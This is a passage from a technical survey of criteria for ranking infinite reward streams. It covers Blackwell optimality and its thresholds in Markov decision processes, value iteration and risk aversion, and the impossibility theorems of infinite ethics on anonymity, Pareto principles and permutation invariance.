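Here g is the gain. The *bias* h measures how much more the policy earns, in total, than a steady income of g. To calculate it, subtract g from every reward and take the discounted sum of what remains as γ rises to 1. For u, the remainders are 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., with discounted sum 1/(1 + γ), so the bias is 1/2. For v, the discounted sum is c − 1/(1 + γ), so the bias is c − 1/2. Expanding 1/(1 + γ) gives the next term as well:

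| Stream | Gain g | Bias h | Next term k |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| v | 1 | c − 1/2 | −1/4 |

As γ approaches 1, each term outweighs all those after it, so the first term on which two policies differ decides which is better for γ near 1. In 1969 Veinott turned this into a sequence of increasingly strict criteria. The first requires a policy to have the highest gain. The second also requires the highest bias among policies with that gain, and each later criterion adds one more term. A *Blackwell-optimal* policy, which is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1, satisfies all of them. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, recall that in an MDP with n states, terms beyond the one in (1 − γ)^(n−2) are never needed. The example has three states and needs that last term when c = 1. The biases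 are then equal, but u has the higher k, so only a1 is Blackwell optimal.

Veinott's criterion corresponds to the bias rung. The discounted sum of the differences between two streams can be rewritten in terms of the leads:

(u_1 − v_1) + γ(u_2 − v_2) + γ²(u_3 − v_3) + ... = (1 − γ)(S_1 + γS_2 + γ²S_3 + ...).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the leads, with weights that decline geometrically. Letting γ rise to 1 gives the Abel limit of the leads, whereas Veinott took their Cesàro limit. Steven Lippman showed in 1969 that the two approaches select the same policies in finite MDPs. *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* (Denardo, 1970) reduces the search for a policy with the highest bias to three simpler decision problems, solved in sequence.

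Each successive criterion is more sensitive to the order of rewards. Swapping each pair of neighbours in u gives 0, 2, 0, 2, ..., which has the same gain but a bias of −1/2 instead of 1/2. Reordering finitely many rewards does not change the bias, because the running totals are the same after the last reward moved, but it can change the next term, the coefficient of 1 − γ. For example, the discounted sum of 1, 0, 0, 0, ... is 1, while that of 0, 1, 0, 0, ... is γ, or 1 − (1 − γ). Criteria that stop at the bias treat these two streams as equal, whereas a Blackwell-optimal agent takes the single reward sooner, even though it is as patient as discounting allows.

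### Why a Blackwell-optimal policy exists

Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has a stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Pitera and Stettner (2026) outline the usual proof in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*.

First, for each γ, some stationary policy that never randomises is optimal, and a finite MDP has only finitely many such policies. For example, an MDP with 10 states and 2 actions in each has 1,024.

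The second concerns how the value of each policy varies with γ. Let P be the matrix of a policy's transition probabilities and r the list of its rewards in each state. The policy's discounted values v satisfy v = r + γPv. Solving these linear equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio, so unless it is always 0, it is 0 for only finitely many γ.

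There are only finitely many discount factors γ below 1 at which two policies have the same value from some starting state, leaving out pairs whose values from that state are equal at every γ. Above the largest of these discount factors, the ranking of policies from each starting state does not change, so a policy that is optimal for one discount factor in that range is optimal for all the others. These discount factors also divide the range from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy.

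The comparison here still works when a lead oscillates forever. In the example, u's discounted lead over v is 2/(1 + γ) − c, which changes sign at most once as γ rises to 1.

### When no policy is optimal

In the Denardo–Miller example, the agent leaves s1 and can never revise its choice. Jonsson reports that Andrzej Nowak and Oscar Vega-Amaya found in 1999 that optimal policies can fail to exist even without this irreversibility, in *ergodic* MDPs, where every stationary policy keeps returning to every state.

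Such a case is easy to construct for catching-up. Suppose an agent repeats a three-step cycle. At the first step it chooses action a, which gives a reward of 1, or action b, which gives 0. Action a leads to the left branch with probability 3/4 and to the right branch with probability 1/4, and action b reverses these probabilities. The left branch gives 0 and then 2, while the right branch gives 4 and then 0. Both branches then return to the start.

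| Step in the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward if the agent always takes a | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Expected reward if it always takes b | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Lead of a | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The same leads recur in every cycle. An agent that takes b with probability q in some cycle is q behind the always-a policy after the first step, and 1 − q behind the always-b policy after the second. These two shortfalls sum to 1, so they cannot both tend to 0, and no policy is optimal under catching-up. The leads average 0, so average-overtaking ranks a and b equally. The discounted lead of a over one cycle is 1 − 2γ + γ² = (1 − γ)², which is positive, so always taking a is Blackwell optimal.

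Some problems have no optimal policy even under a much weaker definition. In a *reachability problem*, the agent tries to reach a target state. In *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019) say that one strategy overtakes another if, from some date on, it always has the higher probability of having reached the target. They call a strategy optimal if no other strategy overtakes it. These probabilities are running totals if reaching the target earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0.

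In their counterexample, the ordinary action succeeds with probability 1/2 at each step. The agent may switch once to another route, which succeeds with probability 3/4 at the first step, 0 at the second, and 1/2 at each step after that. Two steps of either kind leave a 1/4 chance of failure, so the switch improves the odds only at the date immediately after it. A strategy that fixes the time of the switch in advance gains at one date at most. A strategy that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to switch gains a little at every date, so it overtakes every strategy with a fixed switching time. But the agent can always do better by moving some of the probability of switching from one early step to all the later ones. Every strategy is therefore overtaken by another, much as every saver in an economy with unbounded utility could gain by saving more.

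This failure depends on the coincidence that 1/4 equals 1/2 times 1/2. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities are drawn from a continuous distribution, some stationary strategy overtakes every other stationary strategy. The Denardo–Miller example, by contrast, works for every c between 0 and 2, because both actions lead into the same cycle.

*Sporadic overtaking*, which goes back to a 1984 paper by Stern, requires only that no rival overtakes a policy. A policy is sporadically overtaking optimal if, against each rival, it is level or ahead at infinitely many dates. The criterion resembles weak maximality in growth theory, and it too excludes very little. In the Denardo–Miller example, both actions pass at c = 0.01 and at c = 1.99. It does have a useful connection with discounting. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, building on work by Flesch, Predtetchinski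 and Solan, show that in an MDP without chance a Blackwell-optimal policy passes an even stricter test, under which no rival that avoids randomising can be at least level with it from some date on and ahead at infinitely many dates.

When outcomes are random, discounting and overtaking can recommend different policies. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues compare a steady 11% chance of arrival at each step with a 50% chance at the first step and 10% at each step after that. Arrival takes about 9.1 steps on average with the steady option and 6 with the early one. Yet from step 53 on, when each option has only about a 0.2% chance of not having arrived, the steady option has the higher probability of having arrived, so it overtakes the early one. Catching-up ranks them equally because both probabilities tend to 1. For γ near 1, discounting favours the early option, since the first term in which the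 two values differ depends on the expected time of arrival. (For this reason, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Blackwell optimality to train language models to reason more briefly without losing accuracy.) If the aim is to arrive soon, overtaking gives the wrong answer in this example, because it ranks the options by their chances at dates that the agent will almost never have to wait for.

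### How close to 1 is close enough

Blackwell's theorem gives no bound on how close to 1 the discount factor γ has to be. The *Blackwell threshold* is the smallest number such that, for every γ above it, all policies optimal at γ are Blackwell optimal. In the Denardo–Miller example with c between 1 and 2, the agent should choose a2, but a1 has the higher discounted value until γ exceeds 2/c − 1. The threshold is about 0.82 for c = 1.1, 0.98 for c = 1.01 and 0.998 for c = 1.001. It approaches 1 as c does, so a general bound must depend on how finely the rewards can vary.

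The bounds that Allamigeon and colleagues published in October 2026 therefore assume that rewards are whole numbers between −W and W and that all transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M. With n states and γ written as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is an interest rate, any positive ρ below

1/(4 · W · M^(n−1) · C)

is low enough, where C is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1 (6 when n = 3, for example). For c = 3/2, doubling the rewards makes them whole numbers no larger than 4. The formula then gives ρ = 1/96, or γ of about 0.99, although the true threshold is 1/3.

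The proof uses the polynomials behind Blackwell's theorem. The threshold, expressed as an interest rate, is a positive root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. A result of Cauchy implies that such a root is at least 1/(2H), where H is the size of the largest coefficient. Earlier researchers had compared all pairs of policies, which produced polynomials of degree about 2n. Allamigeon and colleagues showed that comparing policies that differ in a single state is enough, which reduces the degree to n − 1 and the coefficients by even more.

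The threshold can be extremely close to 1. In an example from the same paper, restated here with rewards in place of costs, the agent can stay at the bottom of a staircase for nothing or lose 2W − 1 to try to climb it. Each of the n − 1 stairs is climbed with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top it earns 1 per time step forever. An attempt succeeds with probability 1/M^(n−1), so climbing is worthwhile only for an agent patient enough to wait through about M^(n−1) attempts. With 10 states, M = 10 and W = 1, the interest rate has to be below about one in a billion. The general bound for this case is about one in 1.8 trillion. The gap comes mainly from the factor C, and closing it is an open problem.

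When there is no chance involved, the threshold cannot be as extreme. For a fixed W, Allamigeon and colleagues find that 1/ρ is at most on the order of exp(k√n log n) for some constant k, and give examples in which it exceeds exp(k′(n log n)^(1/3)) for another constant k′. They also show that the number of terms one must compare to find a Blackwell-optimal policy grows like √n, instead of n − 2.

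These figures matter because standard methods take longer to find an optimal policy as γ approaches 1. They describe the worst case, which may depend on finely balanced rewards. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, study two-player games without chance, for which all known deterministic algorithms need exponential time in the worst case. They show that a variant of Howard's method takes polynomial time on average if small random amounts are added to the rewards. They also note that earlier work rules out such a result for the method in MDPs with chance.

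### Value iteration for systems that run in cycles

One can also compute a policy without choosing a discount factor. *Value iteration* finds the best total for a horizon of N steps from the best totals for N − 1 steps, and lets N grow. In the Denardo–Miller example with c between 0 and 2, it never settles on a policy, because a1 is better for every odd horizon and a2 for every even one.

Mair, Schwenkel and colleagues (2025), in *The Cesàro Value Iteration*, give an example in which the method converges to the wrong answer. They minimise costs, measured relative to the lowest possible long-run average. From the starting state, the system can move to a first state at a cost of 2 or a second at a cost of 1, and it can stay in either forever at no further cost. From the first state, it can also make a final move that costs −3. For every horizon of at least two steps, the best plan is to go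 to the first state and make that move at the end, for a total cost of −1. An endless horizon has no last step, so the move is never worth making and the lowest cost is 1.

Their remedy is to multiply the earlier result by (N − 1)/N at the N-th iteration:

V_N(state) = the smallest value, over all actions, of cost + ((N − 1)/N) · V_(N−1)(next state).

Unrolling this formula gives the weights 1, 1 − 1/N, 1 − 2/N, ..., the same weights as averaging the running totals over the first N steps. The last step has a weight of only 1/N, so the bargain is no longer attractive, and the computed cost in the example is 1 − 1/N, which tends to the correct value. In the Denardo–Miller example with c = 1.2, the modified method still selects a1 for horizons of 1 and 3 steps, ranks a1 and a2 equally at 5, and selects a2 from 6 onwards.

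Earlier researchers had used the same iteration to find the highest average reward in finite MDPs. Mair and colleagues extend it to deterministic systems whose states vary continuously, such as those in engineering control. They prove that it converges if the system is best run in a single repeating cycle, any departure from that cycle gives a strictly worse result, and the system can reach the cycle from every state in a limited time. Under these conditions, many other weights that fall from 1 to 0 over the horizon lead to the same limit as the straight-line weights. When the best undiscounted total is well defined, the limit equals that total.

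### Aversion to risk

All these results concern expected rewards. An agent that dislikes risk might instead score a random total S by

(1/κ) ln E[exp(κS)],

where E stands for the expected value and κ is negative. As κ approaches 0, the score approaches the ordinary expected total. Pitera and Stettner explain why Blackwell's theorem does not carry over to this score. Discounting makes later rewards smaller, and risks over smaller amounts matter less. From step n on, an agent with risk parameter κ behaves like one that starts afresh with the parameter κγ^n. Its best policy for a given γ therefore usually changes over time, and the proof can no longer search a finite list of stationary policies.

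A weaker theorem holds if every action can lead from any state to any other. For each n, if γ is close enough to 1, an agent that always uses the discounted agent's rule for step n has the best possible risk-adjusted long-run average. How close γ has to be depends on n. If γ is fixed instead, κγ^n tends to 0 as n grows, and the discounted agent eventually settles on a policy that suits an agent almost indifferent to risk. The two results take the limits in different orders. At step 100, κγ^n is about 0.99κ for γ = 0.9999 but only 0.37κ for γ = 0.99.

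The two limits can lead to opposite actions. Pitera and Stettner describe an agent that almost always alternates between a home state and one of two others, which pay 0 and 8. At home it can take a gamble that pays nothing now and leads to each of the others about half the time, or a safer action that pays 1 now but leads to the state paying 8 only about a tenth of the time. Ignoring the small chances of other moves, the gamble earns 4 per round trip on average and the safer action 1.8. But with κ = −1, the gamble scores 0.69 and the safer action 1.11. An agent with κ = −1 therefore takes the safer action at any given step if γ is close enough to 1, but with γ fixed it eventually switches to the gamble for good.

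## What must be given up if order is not to count, from 1965

Overtaking and catching-up treat a stream and any finite reordering of it as equally good, but they leave some pairs of streams unranked, and no continuous score represents them. From 1965 on, economists and philosophers proved that much of this is unavoidable. They assumed Strong Pareto and some requirement that order should not count, and worked out which other properties an evaluation must lack. An evaluation must give up more as the requirement covers more reorderings.

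### No continuous score

In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that no complete and continuous ranking of streams of utilities between 0 and 1 satisfies both Strong Pareto and finite anonymity. A ranking is *complete* if, for any two streams, it ranks at least one as at least as good as the other. Diamond called two streams close if they are close in every period. A ranking is *continuous* if the limit of streams that are no better than a stream u is also no better than u, and likewise for streams that are no worse. Diamond credited the theorem to Menahem Yaari, according to *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014).

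The theorem has a short proof. Suppose the stream u lists every fraction from 0 to 1 once, in any order. For each n, u contains the levels 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. Raising the generation at 0 to 1 and lowering the other n generations by 1/n each only reorders these levels, so by finite anonymity the new stream is exactly as good as u. With n = 100, one generation gains 1 and a hundred generations lose 0.01 each. As n grows, the individual losses shrink to 0, and the new streams approach u with its 0 replaced by 1. Continuity implies that this limit is no better than u, which contradicts Strong Pareto because one generation is better off and none is worse off.

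Continuity is the most technical of the three conditions, and it depends on which streams count as close. Lauwers points out that if no two different streams count as close, every ranking is continuous. Later authors therefore asked what remains possible without continuity.

### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying Strong Pareto and finite anonymity exist. One can start from an incomplete ranking, under which u is at least as good as v if some finite reordering of u is at least as high as v in every position. It satisfies both conditions but cannot compare 1, 0, 0, 0, ... with 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, .... By a lemma of Edward Szpilrajn, some complete ranking preserves all the comparisons the incomplete one makes. The lemma depends on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices without a rule for making them,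 so Svensson's proof shows that a complete ranking exists but does not construct one.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued score can represent such a ranking, even if the score is discontinuous and the only utility levels are 0 and 1. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) reuses their technique, which works as follows in the original case.

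Let q_1, q_2, q_3, ... be a numbering of the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 at position n if q_n is below r, and a 0 otherwise. Let z(r) be the same stream with one of its 0s raised to 1. By Strong Pareto, any score W must be higher for z(r) than for x(r), so there is a gap between the two scores.

For any larger number s, infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so x(s) has 1s at infinitely many positions where x(r) has 0s. If the extra 1 in z(r) is not already at one of these positions, finite anonymity lets us swap it into one without changing the score. Then x(s) is nowhere lower than z(r) and is higher at infinitely many positions, so W gives x(s) a higher score. The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap. Since every gap contains a fraction, each real number between 0 and 1 would have a fraction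 of its own. That is impossible, because one can number the fractions 1, 2, 3, ... but not the real numbers.

Dubey and colleagues show that the impossibility still holds under a much weaker Pareto condition. Under this condition, an improvement has to count only if the share of improved positions among the first n comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again as n grows.

A complete ranking without a score could still guide decisions if someone could describe it. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody can, and William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) confirmed this. Lauwers showed that any complete ranking with the two properties yields a *non-Ramsey* collection, which is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has one infinite subset in the collection and another outside it. Ordinary collections lack this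 property. For example, the collection of infinite sets whose smallest member is even contains every infinite subset of the even numbers. Proving that a non-Ramsey collection exists requires some form of the axiom of choice. Zame reached the same conclusion using sets that have no well-defined size.

Lauwers's theorem holds even when the only levels are 0 and 1 and the Pareto condition applies only to improvements at infinitely many positions. Lauwers concludes that Svensson's existence proof "contributes almost nothing" to the question of how to rank streams. A planner could know that a complete ranking exists and still have no way to find out how it ranks two streams whose order the axioms don't settle.

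### Reordering one stream

*Full anonymity* extends equal treatment to infinite reorderings, and it contradicts Strong Pareto directly, without any assumption about completeness or continuity. Start with 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, .... Move the term at position 3 to position 2, the term at 5 to 3, the term at 7 to 5, and so on. Move the term at position 2 to position 4, the term at 4 to 6, and so on. The result is

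1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ....

The 0s that filled positions 2, 4, 6, ... now fill only 4, 6, 8, .... This is possible because the members of an infinite set can be paired one-to-one with those of a proper subset. Under full anonymity the two streams are equally good, but under Strong Pareto the second is better. Luc Van Liedekerke pointed out this conflict in 1995.

Fleurbaey and Michel found a reordering that makes every generation better off:

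| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 3/2 | 1/3 | 7/4 | 1/5 | 11/6 |
| After | 3/2 | 7/4 | 1 | 11/6 | 1/3 | 15/8 |

The levels ..., 1/5, 1/3, 1, 3/2, 7/4, 11/6, ... have no lowest or highest member. If each generation moves up one level, every level still occurs exactly once, so full anonymity requires indifference even though every generation is better off. Full anonymity therefore also contradicts *weak Pareto*, which requires a strict preference only when every term is higher.

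In both examples the terms move along an endless chain of positions. A reordering that instead moves each term around a finite loop of positions can never produce a Pareto improvement, because levels that rise along a loop must fall again before it closes. Mitra and Basu showed in 2007 that a group of such reorderings is compatible with Strong Pareto. One example is the group of *fixed-step* reorderings, which shuffle terms only within successive blocks of some fixed length.

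Swapping all neighbouring pairs is a fixed-step reordering, so anonymity for this group makes x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) equally good. Any ranking that treats x and y as equally good and satisfies Strong Pareto must violate stationarity, as shown earlier for Fleurbaey and Michel's block criterion.

### Reordering both streams

A weaker axiom, *permutation invariance*, avoids these contradictions. It requires only that the ranking of two streams stay the same when both are reordered in the same way. The ranking can then depend on how many positions have each pair of levels, but not on where those positions are. For example, a ranking based on Strong Pareto alone satisfies this axiom, which is also called relative anonymity or isomorphism invariance, among other names.

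If a ranking compares any two streams that differ in only finitely many places, permutation invariance implies finite anonymity. Let u′ be u with two of its terms swapped. Making the same swap in both streams turns each into the other, so if one were strictly better, the other would be too. This is impossible, so u and u′ must be equally good.

The same argument excludes catching-up, which ranks x above y even though swapping neighbouring terms in both streams turns each into the other. It also excludes overtaking as defined earlier, which ranks x higher because x is never behind and repeatedly ahead. Asheim and colleagues use a stricter form that cannot compare x and y, because it requires the better stream to be ahead at every cut-off from some date on. Permutation invariance excludes that form too, because in their example with the first term of x raised to 3/2, reordering both streams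 turns a permanent lead into a permanent deficit.

Ranking by long-run average also violates permutation invariance. In the job schedules A = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and B = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...), A has a 1 and B a 0 at steps 3, 5, 9, 11, and so on, while B has a 1 and A a 0 at steps 4, 10, 16, and so on. Both lists of steps are endless, so a reordering can swap them, turning A into B and B into A. Under permutation invariance, A therefore cannot be strictly better than B, but the long-run average ranks A higher because its average is 1/2 and B's is 1/3.

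Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, raises the same objection to the limit-discounted criterion. The criterion ranks 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, ... above 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, ..., although the two worlds could contain the same people at the same welfare levels in a different temporal order.

The philosopher Amanda Askell also proved that no complete ranking satisfies both permutation invariance and Strong Pareto. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman 2024) gives a short version of the argument. Applied to the alternating pair, the argument uses a third stream, x⁻ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is x with its first 1 changed to 0.

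1. Swapping positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on exchanges x and y. Neither can be strictly better, because the other would then be strictly better as well.
2. Suppose they are equally good. Since x is better than x⁻ by Strong Pareto, y is also better than x⁻.
3. Swapping positions 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on exchanges y and x⁻. So x⁻ is also better than y, which is a contradiction.

So x and y must be incomparable. This result goes further than those of Zame and Lauwers because it rules out all complete rankings, including those that nobody could describe. The proof also requires very little invariance. Its two reorderings move each term by at most one place, so they leave the long-run average of every bounded stream unchanged. Restricting permutation invariance to such reorderings would therefore not restore completeness.

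Askell's own version also covers worlds that have no people in common. Suppose that worlds w1 and w2 each contain infinitely many people at level 1 and infinitely many at level 0. We can pair each person in w1 with someone in w2 who is at least as well off, and in some pairs better off. If the people in every pair trade places, we get a world w3, in which the people of w2 have the levels of w1, and a world w4, in which the people of w1 have the levels of w2. By Strong Pareto, w2 is better than w3, and w4 is better than w1. If w1 were at least as good as w2, then w3 would be at least as good as w4, because the two pairs of worlds differ only in who occupies which place. But then w1 would be better than itself, so w1 is not at least as good as w2. Pairing people the other way shows that w2 is not at least as good as w1 either.

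Askell would rather give up completeness than any of the other assumptions. Without transitivity, rankings can be circular. Without permutation invariance, the ranking of two worlds could depend on whether they contain a particular person or an exact counterpart of that person. This second argument is open to dispute when applied to generations, because earlier and later dates differ in more than name. Someone who thinks that the order of events matters in itself can reject permutation invariance and keep catching-up. Askell replies that it is unfair to give people's welfare more weight because of when they live. Goodman and Lederman add the practical difficulty that, if a single generation can contain infinitely many people, time does not put those people in a sequence, so overtaking does not determine how to count them.

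### A criterion that uses no order

Asheim and colleagues constructed a version of overtaking that satisfies permutation invariance. Under *time-invariant overtaking*, u is at least as good as v if there is a finite set of positions M such that, for every finite set N containing M, the total of u over N is at least that of v. The numbering of the positions doesn't matter because the criterion uses every finite set containing M, while ordinary overtaking compares totals only over the sets {1, 2, ..., T}. Time-invariant overtaking also satisfies Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity.

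Consider these two streams:

u = (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), v = (−1, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ...).

The differences, u minus v, are 2, −1/2, −1/4, −1/8, and so on. Over any finite set of positions that includes the first, u's total exceeds v's by more than 1, so u is better. The earlier criterion that Basu and Mitra proposed in 2007 cannot rank this pair. It requires one stream to be at least as high as the other at all but finitely many positions, and v is higher at every position after the first.

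According to Asheim and colleagues, their criterion leaves two streams u and v unranked exactly when one reordering, applied to both, puts u ahead at every cut-off and another puts v ahead at every cut-off. For the alternating pair, counting positions in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, ... gives x a lead of 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, and so on. The order 2, 4, 1, 6, 3, 8, 5, ... gives y the same lead.

### The most that an order-free ranking can compare

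Jeremy Goodman and Harvey Lederman proved that, under certain assumptions, no other order-free ranking can settle more cases than time-invariant overtaking. Their theorem concerns the *sum criterion*, under which u is at least as good as v if the differences u − v have an unconditional sum of at least 0, or add up to plus infinity in every order.

They consider streams of real numbers that each take only finitely many different values, and rankings that are transitive but may be incomplete. Besides Strong Pareto and permutation invariance, they assume *Quasi-Independence*: if w is at least as good as v, then for any stream u and any α from 0 to 1, αw + (1 − α)u is at least as good as αv + (1 − α)u. Streams are mixed position by position, so mixing 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and 0, 2, 0, 2, ... half and half gives 1, 1, 1, 1, ....

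By the theorem, the sum criterion is the *largest* ranking that satisfies these assumptions, meaning that whenever any such ranking ranks one stream at least as high as another, the sum criterion does too. If the only values are 0 and 1, the result holds without Quasi-Independence.

When each stream takes finitely many values, the non-zero differences between two streams cannot become arbitrarily small. The criterion then reduces to counting:

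- If u is higher at infinitely many positions and v at only finitely many, u is better.
- If the streams differ at only finitely many positions, the one with the larger total over those positions is better.
- If each stream is higher at infinitely many positions, they are not comparable.

Time-invariant overtaking and Basu and Mitra's criterion rank these streams the same way as the sum criterion. The criteria can differ on streams with infinitely many values. For example, the sum criterion ranks 1, 0, 0, 0, ... and 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... as equally good, while time-invariant overtaking ranks the first higher.

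The main step of the proof is easy to follow for w = (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and v = (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). Suppose that w is at least as good as v. Reordering both streams leaves v unchanged, but can spread the 2s in w more thinly. By permutation invariance, each of these three streams is then also at least as good as v:

2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, ...
0, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, ...
0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 2, ...

By Quasi-Independence and transitivity, the average of these reorderings is also at least as good as v. But the average is 2/3 at every position, so Strong Pareto ranks it below v, which is a contradiction. If instead v is at least as good as w, then reordering w so that 2s fill two thirds of the positions and averaging again gives 4/3 everywhere. The same reasoning makes v at least as good as this average, but Strong Pareto ranks the average above v. So w and v are not comparable. The proof works because reordering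 can give w almost any long-run average, and it also works if the 2s are replaced by 100s.

This makes the sum criterion a ceiling. Earlier theorems established floors by showing that every ranking with certain properties must agree with some criterion wherever that criterion ranks two streams. For instance, Basu and Mitra proved in 2007 that their criterion is the smallest ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and an axiom about comparing gains and losses. On streams with finitely many values, that floor and Goodman and Lederman's ceiling are the same ranking.

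A ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and permutation invariance cannot compare some streams, even when one is higher at most positions. Suppose one stream repeats ninety-nine 1s followed by a 0, while another repeats ninety-nine 0s followed by a 1. The first is higher at 99% of positions, but each is higher at infinitely many, so no such ranking can compare them.

### Who might reject Quasi-Independence

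Egalitarians have a clear reason to reject Quasi-Independence. Suppose someone prefers welfare levels of 1 and 1 for two people to levels of 3 and 0, with everyone else unaffected. By permutation invariance, they must also prefer 1 and 1 to 0 and 3. Quasi-Independence then implies that 1 and 1 is at least as good as an equal mixture of 3 and 0 with 0 and 3, which gives each person 1.5. This contradicts Strong Pareto. An egalitarian can reply that the mixture removes the inequality that motivated the original preference. When two streams differ in only finitely many places, the axioms allow a preference for one only if its total is at least as large, so they assume much of utilitarianism.

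Goodman and Lederman derive Quasi-Independence from two principles about lotteries. The first is that a preference between two options doesn't change if each has the same probability of being replaced by the same third outcome. The second is that two lotteries are equally good if they give each person the same expected welfare. Egalitarians can object to the second principle. One coin toss might decide whether two people both get 1 or both get 0, and another might decide which of them gets 1 and which gets 0. Each person's expected welfare is 1/2 in both lotteries, but only the second lottery is certain to produce inequality.

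Without Quasi-Independence, an order-free ranking can compare pairs that the sum criterion cannot. Asheim and colleagues give a version of time-invariant overtaking based on *leximin*, which compares the worst-off positions first, then the second worst-off, and so on. This version satisfies Strong Pareto, permutation invariance and stationarity, and it ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, ... above 2, 0, 2, 0, .... Dropping Quasi-Independence does not help with the alternating pair, since Askell's proof does not use it.

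Quasi-Independence is harder to reject when the terms are expected rewards, because the mixture αw + (1 − α)u is then the stream of expected rewards from tossing a biased coin at the start and following one plan or the other. Permutation invariance is the more doubtful assumption in that setting, because the rewards come in an order.

The ceiling also depends on the limit on values. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... gains 1 over the stream 0, 1, 0, 1/2, 0, 1/3, ... at every odd position and loses 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... at the even positions. The gains and the losses both add up to infinity, so the sum criterion does not rank the two streams. Goodman and Lederman describe a larger ranking that satisfies all their axioms and ranks the first stream higher, because infinitely many of its gains exceed some fixed size and only finitely many of its losses do. They leave open whether a largest ranking exists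 for all streams of real numbers.

### Full anonymity with a weaker Pareto condition

One can also keep full anonymity and weaken Strong Pareto. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (October 2026), Dubey and Laguzzi constructed a real-valued score that stays the same under every reordering of a stream. The score ranks all streams and satisfies stationarity. Their condition, *almost weak Pareto*, requires a strict preference only if one stream is at least as high as the other at every position and higher at all but finitely many.

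If the possible levels are 1, 2, 3, and so on, the construction counts how many times the lowest level occurs in each stream and ranks the stream with fewer occurrences higher. If the counts are equal and finite, it compares the counts of the second-lowest level, and so on. If both counts are infinite, the streams tie. To turn this ranking into a number, Dubey and Laguzzi use a numbered list of benchmarks, each of which specifies the counts for finitely many levels and sets all later counts to infinity. A stream gets 1/2 for being at least as good as the first benchmark, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. The total represents the ranking exactly, because some benchmark separates any two streams that do not tie. Under Strong Pareto, no numbered list of benchmarks could do this, because Basu and Mitra's proof produces a separate gap for every real number between 0 and 1.

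Dubey and Laguzzi prove that such a score exists only if the set of utility levels has no subset ordered like the whole numbers ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, .... Any finite set qualifies, as does 1, 2, 3, ..., but an interval such as [0, 1] does not. Full anonymity fails on the excluded sets because they contain a ladder like Fleurbaey and Michel's, with no bottom or top, on which everyone can move up a rung. Dubey and Mitra had already shown in 2011 that no real-valued score on such a set satisfies even finite anonymity together with weak Pareto. Complete rankings with these two properties do exist on those sets, but all of them are non-constructive in Lauwers's sense.

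Dubey and Laguzzi also collect results for other Pareto conditions. The table shows when a real-valued score can combine each condition with finite anonymity.

| A stream that is nowhere lower must count as better if it is higher at | Sets of two or more levels for which a score exists |
|---|---|
| any position (Strong Pareto) | none |
| infinitely many positions | none |
| positions with positive upper density | none |
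| positions with positive lower density | finite sets only |
| positions with density 1 | finite sets only |
| all but finitely many positions | sets without a copy of the whole numbers, negative ones included |
| every position (weak Pareto) | the same sets |

Full anonymity is more restrictive than the table suggests. Suppose one stream has 0s at the square numbers and 1s elsewhere, and another has 1s at the numbers one more than a square (2, 5, 10, 17, ...) and 0s elsewhere. Both contain infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, so each is a reordering of the other, and a fully anonymous score must give both the same value. Yet the first stream is never lower than the second and is higher at a set of positions with density 1.

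Dubey and Laguzzi's score ignores many other differences between streams. With levels 0 and 1, it ranks streams by their number of 0s, so all streams with infinitely many 0s tie. Job schedules A and B therefore score the same as a schedule of only 0-jobs. The score differs between 0, 1, 1, 1, ... and 1, 1, 1, 1, ..., but is the same whether 1% or 99% of the jobs are worth 1.

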